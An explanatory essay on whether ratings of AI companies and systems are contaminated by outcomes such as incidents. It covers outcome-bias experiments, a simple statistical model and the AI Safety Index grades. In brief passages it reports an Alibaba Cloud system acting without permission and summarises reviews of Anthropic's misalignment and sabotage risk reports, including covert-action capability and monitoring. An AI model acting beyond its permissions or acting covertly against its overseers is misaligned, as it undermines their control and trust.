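# Whether ratings of AI systems are biased by the outcomes they are meant to measure

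## How an outcome can bias a rating

Expert panels rate AI companies on how carefully they handle safety, users vote on chatbots' answers, and language models grade the work of other language models. Regulators, buyers and journalists treat these ratings as measurements of something they cannot easily observe. But raters usually know a good deal about outcomes, such as an accident or a successful launch, before they rate a system or company, and that knowledge can affect the ratings they give.

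Suppose two equally careful developers test their models to the same depth and would delay a release on the same grounds. Over a year, one has a serious accident and the other, with better luck, has none. If a panel then grades both on safety practice, should their grades differ?

Suppose two developers have equally good practices, but only one has an accident. Whether a rating panel should consider the accident depends on how much it knows about those practices. A panel that knows everything about them should ignore the accident and give equal grades. A panel that has read only a few published policies and some answers to a questionnaire has reason to consider it, because the accident is evidence about the practices the panel hasn't seen. That evidence is misleading in this case, but over many cases a panel that uses it sensibly will grade more accurately than one that ignores it.

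### What links a rating to an outcome

A *rating* is a score that a person, panel or model gives to a system or its developer. The *target quality* is what the rating is meant to measure, such as how careful a developer's safety practice is. The *outcome* is what happened afterwards, such as an accident, a finished task or a commercial success. The outcome depends partly on the target quality and partly on luck.

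*Outcome contamination* is the part of a rating that comes from knowing the outcome, whether or not the rater was right to use it. *Outcome bias* is the narrower case in which the rater gives the result more weight than it deserves as evidence about the decision. Psychologists have disagreed about where to draw the line between the two. Hershey and Baron (1992) criticized research on judgment by outcomes for failing to establish that such judgment is a bias, and Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that one can study it without settling that question. "Contamination" is the useful term when we don't know whether the rater gave the outcome too much weight, as is the case for most real ratings.

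An *incident record* is an entry in a database of reported AI harms or failures, usually drawn from the news. An *administrative record* is data collected under a legal or organisational duty, such as mandatory collision reports for self-driving cars. Both need a measure of *exposure*, which is how much opportunity for harm there was, such as the number of miles driven or conversations held. *Blinding* means hiding the outcome, or the identity of the thing under review, from the rater. A *negative control* is a question whose answer the suspected bias should not affect. For example, if a panel thinks worse of the prose in a company's safety policy after an accident that happened long after publication, something other than the prose has changed the panel's answer. An *automated judge* is a language model that scores the work of other models.

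Ideally, ratings and outcomes agree because quality affects both. Careful developers earn high grades and have fewer accidents. But ratings and outcomes can also agree for four other reasons. The rater may draw a reasonable inference about quality from the outcome. The rater may give the outcome too much weight, which is outcome bias. A good or bad result may change the rater's general impression of a developer and so affect the scores for the developer's separate qualities, an instance of the *halo effect*. Or the rating may come first and change the outcome, as when a poor grade drives customers away.

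### When an accident is fair evidence

In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, half are careful and have a 2% chance of an accident each year, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. On average, 2 careful developers and 10 careless ones have accidents in a year, so 10 of the 12 developers with accidents, or 83%, are careless. A panel that initially gave a developer a 50% chance of being careless should therefore raise its estimate to 83% after learning of an accident. Of the 188 developers without accidents, 90 are careless, so a year without an accident should lower the panel's estimate by only two percentage points, to 48%.

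An accident multiplies the odds that a developer is careless by 5 (10% divided by 2%), while a year without one multiplies them by 0.92 (90% divided by 98%). It therefore takes about 19 quiet years to cancel one accident. So a panel may be right to lower one developer's rating sharply after an accident and give the other almost no credit for a clean record.

How much the panel should change its judgment also depends on what it knew before the accident. If an inspection had already made it 90% confident that the developer was careful, the same accident raises the probability of carelessness from 10% to 36%. At 99% confidence, the probability rises from 1% to about 5%, and at complete certainty it doesn't change.

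*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), the paper that gave outcome bias its name, distinguishes information held only by the person who made the decision, which it calls Actor Information, from information held only by the person judging it afterwards and information held by both. An outcome can be reasonable evidence about Actor Information. Baron and Hershey write that if all anyone knows is that a space shuttle was lost, it is reasonable to start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly. People can also learn from an outcome about risks that nobody understood at the time. They should use that knowledge in future decisions, but shouldn't lower their rating of someone who decided before it was available.

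The 2% and 10% figures assume equal exposure, which real developers don't have. If risk grows with use, a careful developer with five times the usual number of users would have at least one accident in nearly 10% of years. A panel that ignored the number of users would mistake this developer for a careless one through an arithmetic error, without any psychological bias.

### Outcome bias in experiments

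To show that people overuse outcomes, an experimenter has to rule out legitimate uses of them. Baron and Hershey did this by telling the judge everything relevant that the decision maker knew. In their best-known case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

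Twenty undergraduates rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 after success and −0.05 after death. Across all seven matched pairs of medical cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after the good outcome. That probably understates the effect, since every student judged both versions of each case and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

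Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight were confident that they had ignored the outcome, but all four had given higher marks to the successes.

The bias persisted in later experiments in the same paper, which ruled out inferences the students could have drawn from the outcome. They might have suspected that the physician knew something the story left out, or taken the death as a sign of poor surgical skill. In one experiment, the instructions therefore stated that the physician had no further information and did not perform the surgery. The bias shrank to about 3 points on a 60-point scale, but it also affected predictions of the physician's future competence. In another, a man turns down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel,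 so the result reveals nothing more about the quality of his decision. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects still rated the decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

In one experiment, the better decision had the worse outcome. Students read about a classmate who was paid $20 for every red card, drew a card from a deck of unknown composition, and then switched to an ordinary deck. A red card from the unknown deck was a reason to stay with it and a black card was a reason to leave, so switching was a better decision after a loss than after a win. Yet after two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing, while after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

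These were small samples of students at one university. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case in a preregistered online study of 692 people. Each person saw only one version, both versions gave the 8% risk, and participants had to answer questions about the facts correctly before they could proceed. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a wider gap than in the original study. Unlike the Pennsylvania students, most of these participants thought outcomes should count, but the 44 who thought they should not still rated the decision 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Neither experiment included a group that was told no outcome, so neither can show how much of the gap comes from higher ratings after success and how much from lower ratings after a death.

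*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of survey answers from 2,058 Americans, includes a larger but looser repeat of the experiment. The mean judgment was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. When the same people answered again a few weeks later, the figures were 1.64 and 1.04. However, the stated risk of death was 8% in the success version and 2% in the failure version, so people gave the safer operation the lower rating. Because the difference in risk favors the failure version, the gap of 0.78 probably understates outcome bias. The result from Aiyer and colleagues is a better measure of its size.

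Toubia and colleagues built their dataset to test "digital twins", language models that answer a survey in place of a particular person. The twins showed no significant outcome bias, as every one of them approved of the operation whether or not the patient lived. They may have approved because they trusted doctors, since only 4% of them refused a risky vaccine in another question, against about 45% of the humans. Their answers were also all near the top of the scale, which left little room for a gap between the two outcomes, so the result doesn't show that language models are immune to outcome bias.

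Expertise gives limited protection against outcome bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, wrote 21 anaesthesia cases in two versions, differing only in whether the patient's injury was mild and reversible or severe and permanent. Experienced anaesthesiologists were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe. This test is less clean than one that uses a roulette wheel, because a case summary leaves things out and a reviewer might treat a severe injury as evidence about the missing details. It is also the closest of these experiments to the work of a safety panel, where experts read a file and judge the conduct it describes.

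Having no stake in the result does little to prevent this bias either. In a laboratory game in *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), an "agent" spent money to improve a "principal's" chance of a prize, a random draw decided the prize, and the principal could then pay to punish the agent. Principals saw exactly how much effort the agent had made, but still punished bad luck as heavily as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average). Third parties with no stake in the draw did the same.

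Brownback and Kuhn also found that when principals could not see the luck until after they had decided, their punishments tracked effort twice as closely, which is an argument for blinding raters to outcomes. When principals could look at the luck for free, nearly 90% did. Agents understood that luck affected punishment. When they controlled what the principal saw, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad. A company that decides which test results to publicise can be selective in the same way. However, Brownback and Kuhn cite a 2003 experiment by McCabe and colleagues in which only intentions mattered.

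The bias is better established than its causes. Baron and Hershey suggested three reasons for it. First, judging by results works well in most of life, and people may carry the rule into cases where it doesn't apply. Second, a death may draw attention to the arguments against operating. Their data gave this some support, but it could not explain the whole effect. Third, people may treat luck as a personal trait. Brownback and Kuhn found something close to this. Third parties who saw one unlucky round guessed that the agent had made less effort in all the other rounds, even though they had seen the agent's actual effort in the unlucky one.

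Outside the laboratory, hindsight bias also distorts ratings. Once people know what happened, they tend to think it was more likely all along. Baron and Hershey excluded this bias by stating the probabilities, but nobody tells a panel grading an AI company how likely an accident was.

Sometimes the outcome also affects the rater personally. Students rate their teachers after receiving grades, and authors rate reviewers after learning whether their paper got in. *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (2020) calls the effect "outcome-induced bias" and quotes research reporting that an instructor can often double the odds of a high rating by giving A's in place of B's or C's. A university can try to correct for this because it knows everyone's grades, and therefore which way each rating is likely to lean, but the operator of a chatbot often doesn't know whether a user's task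 worked out.

### Halo effects, and ratings that change outcomes

Research on the halo effect goes back to Thorndike (1920), who studied ratings of military officers on qualities that ought to be fairly separate. For three of the raters, scores for physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with scores for intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Thorndike judged such figures "too high and too even". The evenness is the stronger evidence of bias, because real qualities may well be correlated, but there is no obvious reason for physique to correlate about equally with all the others.

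A halo can start from anything, including fame, a product the rater likes, or an outcome. In a 1975 experiment, Staw gave work groups fictitious reports of how well they had performed, and the reports changed how members described the way their group had worked together. A replication, *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance*, got almost exactly the same result with newly formed groups. It also tested groups that had worked together for twelve weeks, and their history weakened the effect of the fictitious reports less than the researchers had expected. The equivalent for an AI company would be an accident that lowers its transparency rating, even though the accident may have no bearing on transparency.

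The best evidence that ratings can alter later outcomes comes from sport, where chance can separate similar performances in a way that is close to a random experiment. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compared football shots that hit the goalpost and went in with shots from similar positions that hit the post and stayed out. The two groups of players did not differ significantly in average performance, according to University of Technology Sydney (2019), Page's employer. But journalists and fans rated the lucky scorers higher, and managers gave them significantly more playing time in the next match. More playing time gives a player more chances to score, so his record can come to match a rating that was originally due to luck.

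*Skin Tone Penalties* (2026) uses the same kind of near-random goal and finds that it raises light-skinned players' ratings more than darker-skinned players' ratings. Over a season, these biased ratings contribute to lower market valuations for darker-skinned players who perform equally well. The size of the bias can therefore depend on who is being rated. A panel might overlook an accident at a company it admires but sharply lower another company's rating for the same accident.

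Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, compared coaches' assessments of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches marked players down sharply after the losses, and turnover among the players tripled. The bias was worse where objective measures were less complete and coaches' judgment had to fill the gaps. If the same is true in AI safety, ratings there would be especially prone to this bias, because there are few objective measures of how careful a developer is.

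A poor safety grade could similarly drive away an AI company's customers or recruits. It could instead embarrass the company into improving, and then a grade that was accurate when given would look wrong a year later.

### A contaminated rating can be a better one

A small model shows what all this does to the usual check on a rating, which is to see whether it agrees with what happened. Let Q be the target quality and L be luck. The outcome is Y = Q + L. The rater has an impression of quality with some error e in it, and adds a share c of the outcome, so the rating is

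R = Q + cY + e.

Q, L and e are independent, and each has variance 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). Putting Q + L in place of Y gives R = (1 + c)Q + cL + e. For independent quantities the variances add, with each coefficient squared:

- The variance of Y is 1 + 1 = 2.
- The variance of R is V = (1 + c)² + c² + 1.
- The covariance of R with Y is (1 + c) + c = 1 + 2c, because they share both Q and L.
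- The covariance of R with Q is 1 + c.
- A later outcome Y′ = Q + L′ has fresh luck, so R shares only Q with it and the covariance is again 1 + c.

A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. With no contamination, c = 0 and V = 2, so the rating correlates 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.50 with the known outcome, 1/√2 = 0.71 with quality, and 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.50 with the later outcome. With c = 0.5, V is 2.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.5, and the correlations rise to 2/√7 = 0.76 with the known outcome, 1.5/√3.5 = 0.80 with quality, and 1.5/√7 = 0.57 with the later outcome. The table adds other raters.

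| Rating | Correlation with known outcome Y | With quality Q | With later outcome Y′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| c = 1 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| c = 2 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Outcome only: R = Y + e | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Raising c from 0 to 0.5 makes the rating more accurate, because the outcome is a second noisy measurement of quality. Accuracy is highest at c = 1, where the rater gives the outcome and the impression equal weight, because both are equally noisy. Above 1, the rater gives the outcome too much weight, which is outcome bias in the strict sense. At c = 0.5, the rating is contaminated by the outcome but not biased, and it would be more accurate if the rater gave the outcome more weight.

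Agreement with the known outcome rises from 0.50 to 0.94 over the first four rows, while accuracy rises a little and then falls back. The raters with c = 0.5 and c = 2 are equally accurate, though one agrees with the outcome much more than the other. The rater in the last row never looked at the developer and only heard the news. That rater's scores are the least accurate in the table, but their agreement with the outcome is 0.82, compared with 0.50 for the honest inspector.

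If the inspector makes no error (drop e from the formula), contamination only makes the rating less accurate. Raising c from 0 to 0.5 then lowers the rating's correlation with quality from 1.00 to 0.95, but raises its correlation with the known outcome from 0.71 to 0.89. Baron and Hershey's subjects were in this position, since they were given all the relevant information. Agreement with an outcome the rater knew about therefore does not show that the rating is valid. Contamination increases that agreement whether it makes the rating more or less accurate, because the rating then partly reflects the same luck that affected the outcome.

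The later outcome is a better standard for checking ratings. In this model its correlation with the rating is always 0.71 times the rating's correlation with quality, whatever c is, so it ranks raters correctly. But even a perfect rating has a correlation of only 0.71 with the later outcome. The maximum correlation is far lower for rare accidents. With the 2% and 10% risks used earlier, a grader who could always tell careful developers from careless ones would achieve a correlation of about 0.17 with a single year's accidents. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes a related point about decisions by language models, which is that scoring them against realised outcomes measures the wrong thing unless strong assumptions hold, for instance that the decision maker can learn the true probabilities.

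The rating also must not influence the later outcome. Suppose an uncontaminated rating, R = Q + e, affects what happens next, so that Y′ = Q + L′ + 0.5R. The correlation between R and Y′ is 0.76, the same as with contamination at c = 0.5, because the algebra is the same with rating and outcome swapped. The rating's correlation with quality is still 0.71. The correlation between rating and outcome cannot distinguish the two cases, so one also needs to know when the raters fixed their scores, what they had heard by then, and who acted on the scores afterwards.

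## How expert panels grade AI companies on safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes a prominent rating of AI companies about twice a year. A panel of academics and policy experts reads a file on each company and gives the company letter grades.

### From evidence to grade

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies. The institute's staff chose 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders can test a model before its release, and sorted them into six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance & Accountability, and Information Sharing. On April 20 the staff emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters companies rarely disclose, and five replied. The staff also collected company documents, research papers, benchmark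 results and news reports until June 3.

Seven reviewers then graded the companies, though not every reviewer graded every domain. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so all nine companies could earn an A. No formula converts the indicators into a grade, so each reviewer decides how much each indicator should count. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

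| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D- | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | C- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- | No |
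| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Overall scores are rounded down to a letter grade. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C, although it appears as a C+ in one sentence of the institute's report.

### Where outcomes enter the grades

Outcomes belong in the Current Harms domain, which the institute defines as covering demonstrated results rather than commitments or processes. Four of its nine indicators are benchmark scores, and three concern protections such as watermarks and user privacy. The other two are new in this edition. One covers a company's record of serious incidents and its response to them, and the other military use of its AI.

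According to the Future of Life Institute, documented harms lowered the grades of companies that had done well on benchmarks. Reviewers cited a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI removed safeguards over time before the death of Adam Raine, a user of its chatbot. They also cited a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. They noted that an Alibaba Cloud system had acted without permission, but credited the company for handling the incident properly.

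The reviewers are supposed to grade outcomes here, so the effect of outcomes on the grades is not contamination. But the overall grade is an unreliable measure of how careful a company is, because the institute's method does not adjust for exposure.

Current Harms makes up a sixth of the overall score, which is enough to change the ranking. xAI has an F in the domain, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each have a C-. Multiplying the overall scores by six gives totals of 3.90 for xAI, 5.28 for Z.ai and 5.22 for Alibaba Cloud. If domain grades round down as overall grades do, an F is worth between 0 and 0.7 and a C- between 1.7 and 2.0. Subtracting those values and dividing by five gives each company's average in the other domains:

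- xAI: between 0.64 and 0.78
- Z.ai: between 0.66 and 0.72
- Alibaba Cloud: between 0.64 and 0.70

The three companies score about the same on the other five domains, so xAI is in seventh place mainly because of its Current Harms grade. Reviewers criticized xAI in that domain because of reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual abuse images of children on a mass scale. Luck probably plays a much smaller part in harm on that scale than in a single accident, and such harm is strong evidence of weak safeguards.

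The comments on military use are harder to interpret. The new indicator covers company practice, including how much a company supplies to armed forces and what policies and safeguards it applies. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral also sought defence work. Yet the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case. They criticised "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians.

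Outcome bias would produce this pattern, in which several companies made similar decisions but the criticism went to the one whose decision was reportedly followed by a disaster. But there are other explanations. Anthropic entered national-security work early, and reviewers, who didn't have to explain their grades, may have marked down other companies without comment. The strike also led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to concede that he did not know how the military had used the system. A reviewer could reasonably count that against Anthropic's oversight of its customers, but should then ask whether the other companies know any more about theirs. Anthropic still received the highest grade in the domain despite the penalty. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the military finding is the panel's view of policy changes, not evidence that military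 use by itself makes a model unsafe.

Outcomes also appear in domains meant to measure practice. Risk Assessment, for example, covers how rigorously a company tests its models. A bad test result doesn't show that the testing was bad, and may even show that it was good enough to find the problem. But the Future of Life Institute explains xAI's D- by citing both "gaping holes" in its evaluations and the worsening behaviour of its Grok 4 model. If Grok 4's behaviour lowered the grade, the grade partly reflects an outcome as well as the quality of xAI's testing.

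In the same domain, another reviewer complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and are out of touch with real risks, "including death". Using outcomes this way is more defensible, because the Raine lawsuit was in the news by August 2025 and the companies had had months to start testing for that kind of harm.

The Governance & Accountability domain includes track records by design. One of its indicators covers whether employees feel able to report safety concerns, and reviewers judge this partly from past incidents. They found that Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but that the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. Although the panel learns of such enforcement from news of an incident, it is evidence about conduct, because a company chooses whether to enforce an agreement and luck has little to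 do with it.

The panel had almost no evidence on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. A lack of reports is weak evidence, especially where incidents are unlikely to become public. All three companies received an F for governance, so the reviewers can't have given the lack of reports much weight.

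### What the reviewers already know

Reviewers would find it difficult to keep incidents out of their grades for the practice domains, even if they wanted to. The Future of Life Institute gave every panellist the full set of grading sheets, so a reviewer grading only Safety Frameworks also had the sheets on lawsuits and military strikes. The sheets are organised by named company, and the panellists are prominent people in the field who would know about most of the incidents anyway.

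Reviewers can still learn from the news about events after the cutoff date for evidence. They received the sheets on June 3 and graded afterwards, in a month when the US government suspended one of Anthropic's models. The institute's introduction discusses that suspension and an OpenAI announcement of June 26. Nobody outside the panel can tell whether such events affected any grade. All but one of the panellists had served on the previous panel, so they already had an impression of most of the companies. A later section covers ways to hide incident history from reviewers.

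The grades suggest that the panel judged the domains somewhat separately. Meta has a D- in Current Harms and a C- in Safety Frameworks, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have the reverse. If incidents or general reputation had determined every grade, each company's grades would be more alike. The differences rule out an overwhelming halo effect but not a moderate one. The institute doesn't release individual reviewers' grades, so outsiders can't check whether the reviewers who were harshest about a company's incidents were also harshest about its practices.

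### Companies that did not answer

The five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) hold the top five places in the index, and the four that didn't answer hold the bottom four. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but the index also penalises not answering in two ways.

Answering the survey affects a company's score directly, because it is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, it would account for one sixtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.07 points. That is small, but Z.ai is only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so a reply from Alibaba Cloud could have reversed their order.

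The second is that a silent company gives reviewers less to grade. Meta and Google DeepMind supplied unpublished details of their whistleblowing arrangements, which the reviewers could then credit. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that relying on public information makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A silent company's low grade may therefore reflect only a lack of disclosure.

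Missing evidence makes outcome contamination more likely, though neither penalty is itself contamination. A reviewer who knows little about a company's practices can more easily rely too much on its incidents, as Ferguson's football coaches did with narrow losses. The risk is greatest for a company like xAI, which did not answer the survey and had a widely reported scandal.

### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

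Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Outcome contamination is a poor explanation for Meta's rise, because Meta had a bad incident record and the new edition gave incidents more attention. Meta had published a fuller safety framework, run more internal and external evaluations, and included catastrophic risks in its bug bounty programme. Reviewers also noticed a change of attitude after a leadership reshuffle. This is softer evidence than the documents, which anyone can check, and it could reflect a better general impression of the company.

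xAI's fall has at least four explanations that don't involve contamination. The institute added the incident indicator, which introduced a harm record that the earlier edition had not scored in the same way. xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition. Reviewers found specific gaps in its work, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research and no procedure connecting risk thresholds to decisions about release. And one of the seven panellists was new. The scandal may have lowered xAI's practice grades too, but the published averages can't separate that effect from the other four.

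The panel based its comments on weakened pledges mostly on the companies' conduct. In earlier safety frameworks, companies had promised to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Reviewers found that Anthropic now promised only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges. A reader can verify such changes by comparing two versions of a framework, without knowing about any accident.

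One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". This criticism is partly about Anthropic's effect on other companies. That effect is a reason to regret the change, but it shouldn't lower the grade for Anthropic's framework, because the new pledge would be just as weak if every competitor had kept its own. The panel still gave the framework a B-, the highest grade of the nine.

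### Scoring documents against fixed criteria

Some indices avoid much of this problem by scoring only what companies have written. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit based in France, scores safety frameworks this way. Coders compare 12 companies' frameworks with 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary measures, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

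AI companies' scores are low. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best practice of every peer would score only 51%, almost three times the median. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reported that Anthropic came first in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings with 35 out of 100. Anthropic also came first in that month's AI Safety Index, with a C+. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

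The agreement on first place is mildly reassuring, because incidents are unlikely to influence a document's score. But the two ratings are no longer independent. For its 2026 Safety Frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, and its own panel did only the grading. If both now rank the frameworks in the same order, that will be partly because they started from the same material.

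Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) applies a similar method to transparency. The latest edition of its *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. It differs from the AI Safety Index in how it handles companies that don't submit information. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports on their own models and six, including Anthropic and xAI, whose reports the Stanford team wrote. Every company therefore has a report in the same format, but a company that writes its own can include facts that an outsider couldn't find.

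With fixed criteria, a second coder can score the same document and compare results, and a critic can dispute a particular score instead of a general impression. Coders can also work from a dated version of a document, so a later accident cannot change the text they score. Fixing scores by a known date also helps with other sources of bias. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers on the Stanford index, took a job at Google in October 2025, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) states that the team had finalised all scores before then.

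The main drawback is that coders grade what a company writes, which may differ from what it does. For example, a coder who read only Meta's whistleblowing policy would have given it a reasonable score and missed the non-disparagement agreement. Reviewers for the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's panel rating, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), stressed a persistent gap between published frameworks and practice across the industry. Grades can also be too low if they miss some of a company's safety work. When SaferAI's 2025 ratings put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, which had earlier had twice Meta's score, DeepMind objected that the ratings did not cover all of its safety work.

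Outcomes can still influence ratings based on a fixed list of criteria, because the people who choose the criteria may do so after seeing what went wrong. Companies rewrite their safety frameworks after accidents, and may also write them to match the criteria. Scores from different years can be hard to compare too. The Stanford team raised the standard for several indicators in 2025, so a company could disclose as much as before and receive a lower score.

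### Separating low risk from good safeguards

An expert can use outcomes and still judge them separately from a company's practices by stating which evidence each part of a conclusion depends on. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, did this when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) into separate claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that serious undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

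Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

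A single grade for "risk" would have hidden the difference between a model's capability and its developer's safeguards. Suppose two developers each have a model that would cause a catastrophe if it could. The first model has a 1% chance of being capable enough, and its developer's safeguards would fail 50% of the time. The second has a 50% chance of being capable enough, and its developer's safeguards would fail 1% of the time. Both developers face a 0.5% risk and will very probably have a clean record. If each then builds a model that is certainly capable enough and keeps the same safeguards, the first developer's risk rises to 50% and the second's to 1%. A panel that graded safeguards by the absence of catastrophes would have given both developers the same grade.

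METR's other reviews also judge a conclusion separately from the support for it. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

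When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, it stated that weeks of deployment without a major incident had raised its confidence. A few weeks without a major incident are weak evidence about rare disasters, but because METR disclosed this evidence, readers who give it less weight can adjust the conclusion. Readers can't adjust the grades in the AI Safety Index this way, because the reviewers' short comments rarely show how much an incident counted.

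These reviews also have limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe theirs as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it required no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review of one company's argument also doesn't rank companies, so it can't replace an index for a reader who wants to compare nine of them.

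### Whether the grades predict incidents

The Future of Life Institute's account of its method and results includes no test of whether companies with low grades go on to have more incidents. A simple comparison of grades with later incidents would be hard to interpret. The overall score already includes past incidents, and a company that had many last year may have many next year because it still has the most users. The grades may also affect later incidents, because the Institute publishes the index to put reputational pressure on companies and advises each one on its website how to raise its future scores.

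## Testing whether an expert index follows outcomes

The AI Safety Index has only nine companies and four editions, so it offers little data for testing whether grades follow incidents. Economists and political scientists have far more data, because experts have rated governments on corruption, competence and democracy for decades. Here the target quality is how well a country is governed, and the outcome is often economic growth. If experts rate a country's courts more highly because its economy boomed, using those ratings to show that good courts cause growth is partly circular.

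### Economic growth and ratings of government

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators are among the most widely used ratings of this kind. The six scores measure perceptions of government effectiveness, rule of law, control of corruption and other aspects of governance in over 200 economies. Bank staff produce them by combining surveys of households and firms with ratings by experts.

Kurtz and Schrank, in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, objected that these are largely the perceptions of people in business. By their count, private investors or their commercial advisers supplied about two-thirds of the most heavily weighted sources in the rule-of-law score. They also found that businesspeople in Latin America trusted the police and courts less than others in the same countries did.

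In a separate article, Kurtz and Schrank argued that perceptions of government follow recent economic performance, which would be outcome contamination. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006) described Kurtz and Schrank's regression and replied to it in *Growth and Governance*. A regression estimates how a score varies with one factor while holding others constant. Kurtz and Schrank held income per head, education and population constant, and found that countries with faster growth in the previous two years had higher scores for government effectiveness.

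Kaufmann and his co-authors, who had built the indicators, repeated the test for all six scores in seven different years. Faster recent growth was associated with a significantly higher score in 32 of the 42 regressions. They then replaced income with its logarithm, which fits the data better, and the measure of education with secondary-school enrolment. Enrolment figures exist for more countries, so the sample grew from about 100 countries to about 150. After these changes, the relationship was significantly positive in only 6 of the 42 regressions and significantly negative in 7. For government effectiveness, the score at the centre of the dispute, the relationship went from significantly positive in all seven years to significantly positive in one year and significantly negative in another.

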